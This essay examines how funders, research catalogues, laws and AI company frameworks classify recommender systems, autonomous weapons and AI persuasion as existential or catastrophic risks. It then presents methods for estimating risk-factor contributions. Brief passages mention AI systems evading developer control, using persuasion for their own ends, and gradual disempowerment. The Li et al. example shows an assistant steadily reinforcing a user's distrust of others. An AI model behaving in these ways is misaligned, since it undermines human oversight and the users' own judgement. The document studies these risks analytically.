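Coefficient Giving has one fund for transformative AI, another for biosecurity, and a third for research and training that cut across both. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, which describes the third fund, defines a global catastrophic risk as anything that could do people "severe or even irreversible harm" worldwide. Its example is a pandemic that collapses the world economy, from which humanity could probably recover. Because the harm doesn't have to be irreversible, the definition includes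 many disasters that would fall far short of a loss threshold of 50%.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excluded projects without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Its two examples of how a catastrophe might happen were people deliberately misusing advanced AI and humanity losing control of powerful systems that act autonomously. The university team that wants to audit video recommendations would have had to show how the recommendations could lead to harm on that scale.

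The call also invited "strategic analysis and threat modeling", so a different team could have applied for funding to study whether AI persuasion makes a catastrophe more likely. Coefficient Giving typically prefers to give new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Researchers can therefore receive a substantial grant to study a technology whose classification is still in doubt.

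The Effective Altruism Forum, where members of the movement publish and discuss their work, has a page for each topic and places some topics under a broader "parent" topic. The parent of its *Autonomous weapon* page is existential risk. This is the most direct classification of any of the three technologies on a list within effective altruism, but it carries little weight because volunteers edit the pages and a parent topic mainly helps readers find related posts.

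The posts on the page disagree with one another. In one, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that people worried about existential risk should care about these weapons. Another is titled "Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons". A third describes military AI as a "contributor" to global catastrophic risk, which is a weaker claim than the parent topic suggests.

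The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* page offers a more suitable concept. It uses Ord's term and pairs it with "existential security factor", meaning anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. A separate EA Forum page, on totalitarian regimes that would be very hard to remove, groups autonomous weapons and AI persuasion with lie detection and mass surveillance. According to that page, advances in these areas could entrench existing regimes or turn democracies into totalitarian ones, though AI might also destabilise such regimes. When contributors wrote the page, nobody had published a detailed analysis of how AI affects this risk.

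### A catalogue of 1,725 risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt outside effective altruism to organize AI risks. The group, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, searched academic databases, followed citations and asked experts for existing frameworks that classify AI risks. They extracted 1,725 risks from the 74 documents that met their criteria.

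They then coded the risks in two ways. The first records who or what causes the harm (a person, an AI system, or a mixed or unclear cause), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. For example, a government's use of a chatbot to write propaganda would count as human, intentional and after deployment. The frameworks attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and 62% of the risks arise after deployment.

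The second coding sorts the risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. All three technologies appear in it, but not as single items.

Slattery and colleagues place autonomous weapons in the domain "malicious actors & misuse", alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That domain suits a terrorist with a swarm of armed drones, but it fits runaway escalation between two armies' machines less well, because neither army need be malicious or misusing anything. Such escalation fits better under "multi-agent risks", a subdomain that appears in only 7% of the frameworks. The pressure on armies to automate because their rivals are doing so belongs under "competitive dynamics". The catalogue allows a risk to span several domains, so none of these placements is wrong, but someone who looked only under weapons would miss two of the main routes from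 autonomous weapons to a catastrophe.

AI persuasion is also divided among several categories. Propaganda aimed at whole populations falls under influence at scale, while manipulation for personal gain shares a subdomain with scams and blackmail. Persuasion is also listed as a dangerous capability that an AI system might use for its own ends. This division helps in assessing existential risk, because a regime or a misaligned AI might be able to make the harm permanent for humanity, while a scammer who uses AI to empty bank accounts has no obvious way to do so.

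Harms from recommender systems fit these subdomains least well. The nearest subdomain covers "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their beliefs and society loses its shared sense of reality. But its description refers to personalised misinformation generated by AI. Most of what recommender systems have ranked was written by people, and much of it was true. Compulsive use has no clear place, though the subdomain on loss of human agency comes close.

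The catalogue can't show which of these harms are existential. It includes risks ranging from plagiarism to pandemics, but Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each one is, or how risks interact. The number of frameworks that mention a risk is a poor substitute for this information. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so it may omit a risk that falls outside its subject. Authors also read one another, so 20 frameworks that mention misinformation may not represent 20 independent judgements.

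Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside their team would classify new risks the same way. Their catalogue is most useful as a checklist and as a warning that the same term can have different meanings. For example, they point out that "privacy" can refer either to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Laws on AI also use "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk" with varying meanings.

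### Legal definitions

In United States law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A permanent world dictatorship would therefore not qualify. It could still count as a global catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. The Act directs federal officials to assess such threats, including those from emerging technologies, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. An official assessing whether AI persuasion is an existential risk under the Act would have to consider whether it could lead to extinction, but not whether it could lead to lock-in.

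California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets a far lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general models) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model also does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

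The law counts only harm from a single incident. This excludes most harm from recommender systems and political persuasion, however large the total, because that harm builds up over many small exposures. Autonomous weapons are a marginal case. The law covers a frontier model that acts without meaningful oversight and does something that would be murder if a person did it, but it exempts lawful activity by the federal government. It might therefore cover a private group's armed drones if a frontier model controlled them, but generally not the US Army's.

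The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. The term covers significant effects on the EU market, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale. The harm does not have to be permanent or cause a minimum number of deaths. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks for every signatory to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

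The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. That is why the Code leaves out autonomous weapons, and the omission is not evidence of how dangerous EU officials think those weapons are.

Recommender systems fall mostly under another European law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks" from their services. This includes how their recommender systems affect matters such as elections, public health and the well-being of children. A regulator could correctly say that recommender systems pose a systemic risk under this law, but a reader who knew only the AI Act would misunderstand. The AI Act uses the term quite differently, and neither law uses it to mean anything close to existential risk.

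China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, separates risks in the technology itself from risks in how people use it. Unusually, it recognisably covers two of the three technologies. It lists "information cocoons", in which personalised services keep showing people more of what they already like, and "cognitive warfare", which includes AI-made propaganda. It also includes the possibility that AI will one day become uncontrollable. Its coverage is wide because it is meant to guide the safe development and use of AI in general, so including information cocoons does not show that Chinese officials consider them a threat to humanity's survival.

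### Persuasion in company frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks have varied in how they treat persuasion.

In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each from low to critical. The persuasion risk was critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Such a model could plausibly help someone take over a country, so the category covered a possible existential risk as well as lesser harms.

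The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion as a tracked category. The tracked categories are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also not among the framework's five research categories, which cover capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

The criteria help to explain why. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even 10,000 deaths would be about one person in 800,000 worldwide, so this is nowhere near an existential threshold. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates also meets five conditions:

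- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible account of the threat ends in harm on the scale just described.
- **Net new:** nobody could have produced the outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can be done to put it right.

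OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit, and the difficulties are easy to see. A company can measure how far a chatbot shifts people's opinions, but this does not measure the potential for thousands of deaths. Propaganda was common before 2021, so a claim that AI makes something new possible has to rest on the propaganda's scale, cost or effectiveness. A campaign that slowly changes what voters believe is not instantaneous, and journalists, opponents or later events may correct those beliefs.

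The last condition would not exclude every slow harm. If a regime used persuasion to make itself permanent, the result would be irremediable and would meet the condition however long it took. This is also the case that matters most for existential risk. If it fails any of the conditions, it fails those on plausibility and measurement, because nobody can test before releasing a model whether it would help keep a dictator in power permanently.

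OpenAI announced the change in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (a document about how its models should behave), a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter instead of a core risk.

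The move had practical consequences because OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the "high" level in a tracked category until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "critical" capability, safeguards must be in place even during development. A ban on political campaigning can limit what customers do with a model, but it does not stop OpenAI from releasing an extraordinarily persuasive one.

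In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly objected to the removal of persuasion. He had thought including it was one of the best things about the first version, especially as similar frameworks at other companies left it out. He also thinks that a company is doomed if it defends only against attacks it can describe in detail. His objection has some force, because requiring a clear causal route favours dangers that resemble past ones, and a very persuasive AI might find a route that nobody had thought of. But a company that tracked every capability with an imaginable route to disaster would have no way to decide what to test. Making persuasion a research category would have been a reasonable compromise, since OpenAI created those categories for threats that it cannot yet describe or measure well enough.

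Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings over one or more conversations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep working to measure the risk.

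By then the EU had published its Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. The Code covers models that help someone distort what people believe or do by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. It includes this risk partly because manipulation threatens democratic processes and fundamental rights. This is broader than OpenAI's focus on deaths and economic damage, and a manipulated election could count as a systemic risk in Europe even if nobody died.

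OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements including California's law and the EU Code. This document covers harmful manipulation as one of its key risk categories, even though persuasion can fall outside the framework that OpenAI wrote by its own criteria. Survey respondents asked whether OpenAI treats AI persuasion as a major risk could therefore answer yes or no, depending on which document they had read.

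Renaming the category from "persuasion" to "harmful manipulation" also narrows it. A chatbot that uses accurate evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory is persuasive but does not belong in the new category. Neither Google DeepMind nor the EU requires the harm to be permanent or worldwide, so their decisions support the view that AI persuasion could do serious damage but leave open whether it could cause an existential catastrophe.

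### Reading the lists together

The table shows where each list puts the three technologies.

| List | Main sorting rule | Recommender systems | Autonomous weapons | AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Scale, neglectedness and solvability | No current entry | Inside entries on power concentration and misuse | Inside power concentration |
| EA Forum | Related topics | Not among the AI threats on its totalitarianism page | Under existential risk | A means of entrenching totalitarian regimes |
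| Coefficient Giving, AI governance call | Relevance to global catastrophe | Eligible only with a route to global catastrophe | The same | The same |
| Slattery and colleagues | Cause, and type of harm | Closest to filter bubbles, under misinformation | Under malicious actors and misuse | Split between influence, fraud and dangerous capabilities |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or damage in one incident | Not covered | Covered only in narrow cases | Not covered, apart from some fraud |
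| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk from general-purpose models | Mostly under a separate law | Military uses exempt | Covered as harmful manipulation |
| China's framework | The technology itself, or its use | Information cocoons | No separate entry | Cognitive warfare |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm and five conditions | No category | No category | Removed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm from a model's capabilities | No category | No category | Added as harmful manipulation |

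Much of the disagreement between the lists comes from their different purposes. The Effective Altruism Forum includes autonomous weapons under existential risk because its editors were grouping related reading, while the EU Code omits them because the EU was writing rules for civilian products. A funder would be mistaken to count the two lists as one vote for and one against treating autonomous weapons as an existential risk.

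Recommender systems have a recognisable place in MIT's catalogue and China's framework, which cover harms of every size, but not in the lists that concentrate on the worst outcomes. This is some evidence that people looking for the largest dangers do not find recommender systems among them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because 80,000 Hours stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI's transformative effects after changing its strategy in April 2025. The company frameworks also deal with new frontier models, while the software that orders a social media feed is usually older and more specialised.

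The disagreement about AI persuasion is substantive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both sell general-purpose models and have safety frameworks meant to cover severe harm, yet within five months OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and Google DeepMind added it to its own. They differed over whether anyone can yet describe and measure how a persuasive model would lead to severe harm. Evidence could settle that question, but it can't settle whether a dictatorship that preserves a tenth of the future's value is an existential catastrophe.

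A list based on experts' concerns would look different again. 80,000 Hours reports a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues in which 1,345 AI researchers rated eleven possible AI harms. The share who felt "substantial" or "extreme" concern was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Ranking existential risks by these figures would put false information above engineered viruses. But Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may have been concerned because a harm would be disastrous, because it was likely, or both, and that the results don't show which. To identify existential harms, a survey designer should ask separately how likely each harm is, how much would be lost, and whether people could ever recover.

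## Tracing and measuring the route from a harm to a catastrophe

Anyone who classifies a harm as existential has to explain how it could end in extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. The route can be direct, where the harm is itself the catastrophe; contributing, where the harm makes a catastrophe from some other source more likely; or accumulative, where many smaller harms build up until humanity can no longer recover. One technology can have all three kinds of route.

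### Direct routes

A route is direct if no step depends on a separate source of catastrophe, even if there are many steps. For example, a ruler with an automated army might take over one country, then others, and eventually hold the whole world permanently.

The line between an existential risk and a risk factor isn't always clear. In the forum thread *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, one commenter imagines a pandemic that decimates humanity, followed by a war that destroys civilisation. People usually call pandemics risks and wars risk factors, but here the war would count as the existential risk merely because it came last. The commenter suspects that the two categories barely differ. A reply suggests that the labels depend on what someone is working on. A specialist in biological policy would see great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent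 a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might say the same of bioterrorism. It is therefore safer to classify routes to catastrophe than technologies, and to ask what else would have to go wrong on each route.

Claims that AI could cause extinction need an especially complete explanation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and some could adapt. Anyone making such a claim has to show why intervention and adaptation would fail and nobody would survive, and the severity of the early stages is not enough to show this.

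### Measuring a contribution

Most claims about AI systems already in use concern contributing routes. Talking to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord measured a contribution by imagining a button that removes the factor for the coming century and asking how far total existential risk would fall. Public health researchers ask a similar question when they estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. If X is an existential catastrophe this century and F is the factor, then in symbols

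contribution of F = Pr(X) − Pr(X without F).

In an invented example, total existential risk this century is 16%, and would be 15.2% without factor F. F therefore contributes 0.8 percentage points, or 5% of the total. Removing it would reduce existential risk as much as removing an independent asteroid threat that accounted for 0.8 points of the total. Real projects rarely remove a factor completely. A project that weakened F by a tenth would cut the risk by 0.08 percentage points, assuming risk falls in proportion.

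The formula is about cause and effect, so a correlation is not enough. The forum commenter describes a risk factor as anything satisfying Pr(X|F) > Pr(X), meaning that catastrophe is more likely given the factor. As the commenter notes, this is equivalent to Pr(F|X) > Pr(F), so the inequality cannot distinguish a cause from an effect or a symptom. For example, sales of fallout shelters would probably rise before a nuclear war, but banning shelters would not make the war less likely. Greaves drew a similar distinction between an event that causes a loss and one that only reveals it.

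### War between great powers

Ord guessed that removing all chance of war between great powers would eliminate about a tenth of existential risk over the next century. Given his estimate of one in six for the total, the contribution is

1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60,

or about 1.7 percentage points. He expected the reduction to come from closer international cooperation and less weapons building. His figure therefore includes harm from the threat of war, even if no war breaks out.

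The post *Can a war cause human extinction?* cites Stephen Clare's estimates of the chance of major wars this century. He put the chance of direct conflict between great powers at around 45%, of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at roughly 10%, and of an extinction-level war at about 1%. The post disputes the 1% estimate. Together, the last two figures imply that about one in ten wars at least as bad as the Second World War would threaten extinction, which is a bold assumption because that war killed only about 3% of the people then alive.

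Clare's 1% and Ord's 1.7 points measure different things. Clare's figure covers only the direct route, an extinction-level war. Ord's also includes indirect effects: rival governments may neglect pandemic defences or rush dangerous weapons into service, and the winner of a war might impose a permanent tyranny. Rivalry could also reduce risk in some ways, for instance by leading countries to develop better defences. Asking what would happen without the factor accounts, at least in principle, for effects that raise risk and those that lower it.

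These numbers also go out of date. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had increased since Russia invaded Ukraine, while the risk from climate change was falling. A factor that acts mainly through nuclear war would therefore contribute more than it did in 2020, even if the factor hadn't changed.

### Why contributions don't add up

Ord warned that the contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one percentage point of existential risk comes from crises that need both a war scare and widespread false reports. Removing either factor would eliminate that risk, so each contributes one point when assessed alone. Adding these contributions gives two points, but removing both factors would cut the risk by only one.

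Adding up each factor's contribution can also give too small a total. If either the war scare or the false reports would be enough to cause the disaster, and both are present, removing just one doesn't reduce the risk. Each therefore appears to contribute nothing, even though removing both would eliminate all the risk they create. Factors that interact need to be assessed together, because two grantmakers who assess them separately could each turn down a worthwhile project.

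People often argue that two moderate disasters could combine into an existential one. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. The combination is more likely if one disaster makes the other more likely, but Ord still found it hard to make the numbers large. In one of his sketches, extreme climate change has a one-in-20 chance and would multiply another risk by ten. If the other risk is extinction from a natural pandemic, which he put at about one in 10,000 this century, the added risk is

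1/20 × (10 − 1) × 1/10,000 = 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000.

A much weaker effect on a larger risk would matter more. Ord thought that the strain climate change puts on governments might increase the biggest risks by about a tenth. He put the risk from AI at 10%, so an increase of a tenth would add one percentage point, more than 200 times as much as the pandemic route. It therefore matters most which risks a factor affects and how large they already are. Ord offered these as rough sketches. He noted that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge consider climate change a much bigger danger than he does, largely because of its indirect effects.

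### A map from existing AI to existential risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, traced how AI that already existed, or that developers had a clear path to building, could contribute to existential risk. They deliberately avoided assuming AGI. Their map has arrows from AI's effects on society to familiar existential risks.

| Effect of AI | How it could contribute | Risk it could increase |
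|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Arms races, war and neglect of safety | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, unaligned AI |
| Changes to what people read and believe | False information and political division | Pandemics, climate change, and other risks that need a political response |
| Surveillance of citizens | Governments gain knowledge of people and power over them | A stable repressive regime |
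| Growth in corporate power | Lobbying and disputes over regulation | Any risk that needs a political response |
| Cyberattacks and defences | Greater tension between states | The risks in the first row |
| Help with biology | Malicious groups design dangerous pathogens | Engineered pandemics |
| Energy used in training | Carbon emissions | Climate change |

All three hard-to-place technologies appear on these routes. Recommender systems help to spread misleading posts, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that a misinformed public might refuse vaccines or quarantine in a pandemic worse than COVID-19. States might invest in autonomous weapons during an arms race. AI persuasion appears as disinformation campaigns and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). Conversational persuasion plays little part because the paper came out months before ChatGPT.

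Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively suggest that relations between states deserve particular attention, because AI's effects on them bear on five of the six sources of risk they identify. They seem less worried about AI's effect on the relationship between a state and its citizens, which increases only the risk of a stable repressive regime. They rightly call any such comparison speculative. Counting the affected risks ignores how strongly AI affects each one and how large each risk is. A permanent world dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe, so surveillance's effect on that one risk could matter more than several weak effects on other risks.

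They also largely set aside the benefits of AI, so the map is best read as a list of routes to investigate. It cannot show whether AI increases a particular risk overall. For example, AI might speed up vaccine development enough to outweigh the harm from medical misinformation.

### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges the idea that an existential catastrophe must be sudden. She quotes Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" whose total effect is bad. Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of AI risk the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In a standard example, a system with the goal of making paperclips kills anyone who might switch it off and turns the world's resources into paperclips.

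Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

The two views are closer than they first appear, because Kasirzadeh's route still ends in a triggering event, which could be the decisive moment that Ord requires. Ord would presumably treat the earlier harms as risk factors, while Kasirzadeh treats the whole build-up as an existential risk. Ord has also considered slow routes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage from his book about "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future".

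The disagreement matters more for prevention. If any of a hundred ordinary shocks could trigger the collapse, stopping one would do little good, and restoring society's ability to recover would help more. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and networked devices run much of daily life. Personalised propaganda and fake evidence have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and authoritarian states have adopted mass surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control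 more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause a financial crash, and people riot. Disinformation has left the public too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse irreversibly.

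Kasirzadeh supports several of the early steps with evidence. She cites research on how a failure in one part of a network can overload the others, as when the loss of one power station causes failures across a grid. She also cites the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society groups in Poland, and an experiment on whether drug-discovery software could help design chemicals similar to the nerve agent VX.

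Other steps are assumptions. The scenario sets the number of jobs lost and assumes that few new ones replace them and that the problems reinforce one another faster than people can fix them. Kasirzadeh's model allows for local recoveries, but its overall trend is towards greater fragility. In a real society, a smaller blackout might persuade governments to strengthen their grids, leaving them better prepared for the large attack.

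The least supported step is the last one, from worldwide disorder to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can reach every country, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a couple of years. Engineered pathogens could make extinction or permanent collapse more plausible, but the scenario mentions them only as background and doesn't include them in its final sequence.

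Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations that would reveal warning signs. She leaves the critical thresholds and probability estimates to later research. Her scenario therefore gives a funder good reason to pay for such research, but the funder cannot yet compare the scenario's probability with that of other risks.

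### Gradual disempowerment

A slow route might have no trigger. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate chain for gradual disempowerment, the slow handover of control to AI. In this chain, AI systems acquire important authority, people become less able to direct events, realistic ways of restoring that ability disappear, and the loss becomes permanent.

The worry is mainly about incentives. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, while companies need them as workers and customers. This gives ordinary people bargaining power even where their votes count for little. If AI did most of the work and fighting, institutions would lose less by ignoring people. A company or country that refused to automate might lose out to one that automated, so the change could continue even if hardly anyone wanted the result.

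Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People may keep the final say, have other systems they can switch to, and run institutions that can change the arrangement. An airline that lets software set its fares can still replace the software. Slow change also gives voters and legislators time to respond. The disagreement is largely about whether competition would make it too expensive to take decisions back, and whether institutions that already depended on AI would still want to do so.

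Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome even if humanity survives in material prosperity. Under an expected-value definition, it counts only if the loss of influence also removes enough of the future's value to cross the loss threshold. Disempowerment might not meet that condition, because people could lose control of a civilisation that continued to treat them very well. Ord's slow slide includes such a loss of value, since more and more of the future is "optimised towards inhuman values".

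Ord's requirement of a decisive event need not exclude this route. Greaves treats an existential catastrophe as a type of possible event, but events can last for decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. An assessor could treat the whole transfer of power as one event and compare the future's expected value before and after it. The catastrophe would be much harder to date, and people might not notice it until it was too late to reverse it.

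### Accumulative harms that may not be existential

A harm can build up for years without threatening civilisation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a person who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and acceptable on its own, but over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts, so the person finds it harder to consider alternatives. The paper offers this as an illustration, not as evidence that every assistant behaves this way.

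They argue that such harms deserve sustained attention, as existential risks do, but not that the two are equally severe. They argue this partly because slow harms are easy to overlook when there is no striking event to investigate. The cause is also hard to identify. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be the cause, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Finding out which is true requires repeated observations and suitable comparisons, whereas a dangerous answer can be copied and checked in minutes.

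Li and colleagues build on Kasirzadeh's work but use "accumulative" more broadly. She describes harms that accumulate until civilisation collapses, whereas the harms they describe may go no further than making a person's judgement less independent. They allow that accumulated effects could contribute to a later catastrophe. If that catastrophe were existential, the effects would be an existential risk factor. A funder can accept their argument for long-term studies of AI users without believing that humanity's future is at stake.

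### Testing a route link by link

Sienicki and Sienicki's most useful rule is that each arrow in a proposed route needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. Evidence for one step does not automatically support the next. Their illustrative route to a catastrophe has seven stages:

1. AI starts or takes part in a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
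4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe engulfs civilisation.
6. Efforts to preserve or restore what matters fail.
7. The outcome is existential.

Some stages may happen together, and a route can begin partway through. For AI systems already in use, the evidence is usually strongest for the first two stages. Researchers can test how a chatbot affects people's opinions or how a feed affects their mood, but they must rely on history, models and judgement to assess whether a society would recover. An assessor should record the evidence for each stage separately, so that many good studies of the second stage do not obscure a lack of evidence for the sixth.

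The next step is to estimate the probabilities. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether AI-written propaganda could lead to a permanent world dictatorship this century. The following numbers are invented:

- There is a 10% chance that the propaganda brings a dictator to power in a major country who would not otherwise have got there.
- If so, there is a 5% chance that the dictator takes over the world.
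- If both of these happen, there is a 2% chance that the dictatorship is permanent.

The probability of the whole chain is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000.

The 10% counts only dictators who "would not otherwise have got there". If it had included every dictator who used the propaganda, and there was an 8% chance of one taking power without it, the propaganda would add only two percentage points at the first link. The result would then fall to one in 50,000.

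Each later probability also has to assume that the earlier links have already happened. The 2% could be too low for a regime that had conquered the whole world, even though very few dictatorships in history have come close to being permanent. Such a regime would have no foreign enemies and might have exceptional technology.

Errors in a chain also multiply. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. An estimate of one in 10,000 could then be as low as about one in 270,000 or as high as about one in 370. Reporting only "one in 10,000" would suggest far more precision than the assessor has.

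Describing a risk as a chain of steps can make it seem more or less likely than it is. Wiblin suggested that a detailed story with several disasters may feel more likely because it is easier to picture, even though each added requirement makes it less likely. A sceptic can make almost any danger look negligible by dividing it into a dozen steps and giving each a low probability. It helps to estimate the total risk directly as well, and to investigate if the two estimates are far apart.

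A chain covers only one route. The same propaganda might also increase the risk of nuclear war, so the assessor has to consider other routes and avoid counting the same disaster twice. The chain is still useful for choosing what to fund, since blocking any essential link blocks that route. In the invented example, a project to protect elections would target the first link, while arms control might target the second.

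### How large a contribution has to be

Almost anything can raise existential risk slightly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map includes the energy used to train AI, and they cite an estimate that training one language model emitted about 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so this adds less than one part in 100 million. Even a thousand times as much would add less than one part in 100,000. Training a model does contribute to climate change, but too little to justify funding climate work as existential risk reduction. The technology industry's total emissions, which they put at 3% to 3.6% of the world's in 2020, deserve a separate assessment.

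Ord worried that the idea of a risk factor could lead people to spread their efforts too widely. Better education, for example, probably makes society safer, but so do many other popular causes. People who switched to these causes might abandon neglected work on specific dangers. Koehler, one of his interviewers, suggested that people might be tempted to decide that whatever they already wanted to work on was a risk factor.

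Setting a minimum size for significant risk factors helps to exclude most ordinary social problems. A reasonable minimum is an increase in existential risk of one in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, over the coming century, which is still low enough to include factors much smaller than great-power war. For comparison, Ord's estimates for the same period are no more than about one in 10,000 for all natural risks together, one in 1,000 for the direct risk from climate change, and between one in 1,000 and one in 100 for climate change's contribution as a risk factor.

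The minimum of one in 1,000 is a judgement, and a funder with more money might set it lower. By this standard, the factor that contributes 0.8 percentage points is clearly significant. The propaganda chain falls short of the minimum by a factor of ten, although the top of its range exceeds it. A small research grant to narrow that range would be easier to justify than a large programme against propaganda as an existential threat.

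A project to reduce a risk factor may not be worthwhile even if the factor contributes a lot to existential risk. Ord noted that some factors are so broad that nearly everything affects them, so any one person can make only a tiny difference. A grantmaker needs to estimate both how much the factor contributes and how much of it the project would remove.

### Four possible verdicts

An assessor who has traced the routes and estimated their size can reach one of four verdicts.

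| Verdict | When it applies | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Direct existential risk | The harm could become an existential catastrophe without a separate source of catastrophe, and evidence or argument supports every link | Other existential risks, by probability |
| Significant existential risk factor | Removing the harm would cut existential risk this century by at least about one in 1,000 | Direct risks and other factors, by contribution |
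| Global catastrophic risk | The harm could cause a worldwide disaster, but humanity would probably recover and the contribution to existential risk is below the minimum | Other global disasters, by likelihood and damage |
| Serious harm to judge on its own scale | The harm is real, but no well-supported route leads to a worldwide disaster | Other present-day problems, by the benefit of reducing them |

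The four verdicts also cover accumulative routes. If a build-up of harms could by itself end in permanent collapse, the build-up as a whole is a direct existential risk. Each technology that contributes to it is a risk factor, and a significant one if removing that technology alone would reduce the risk enough. If removing any one of them would reduce the risk only a little but removing several would reduce it a lot, the assessor should judge them as a group.

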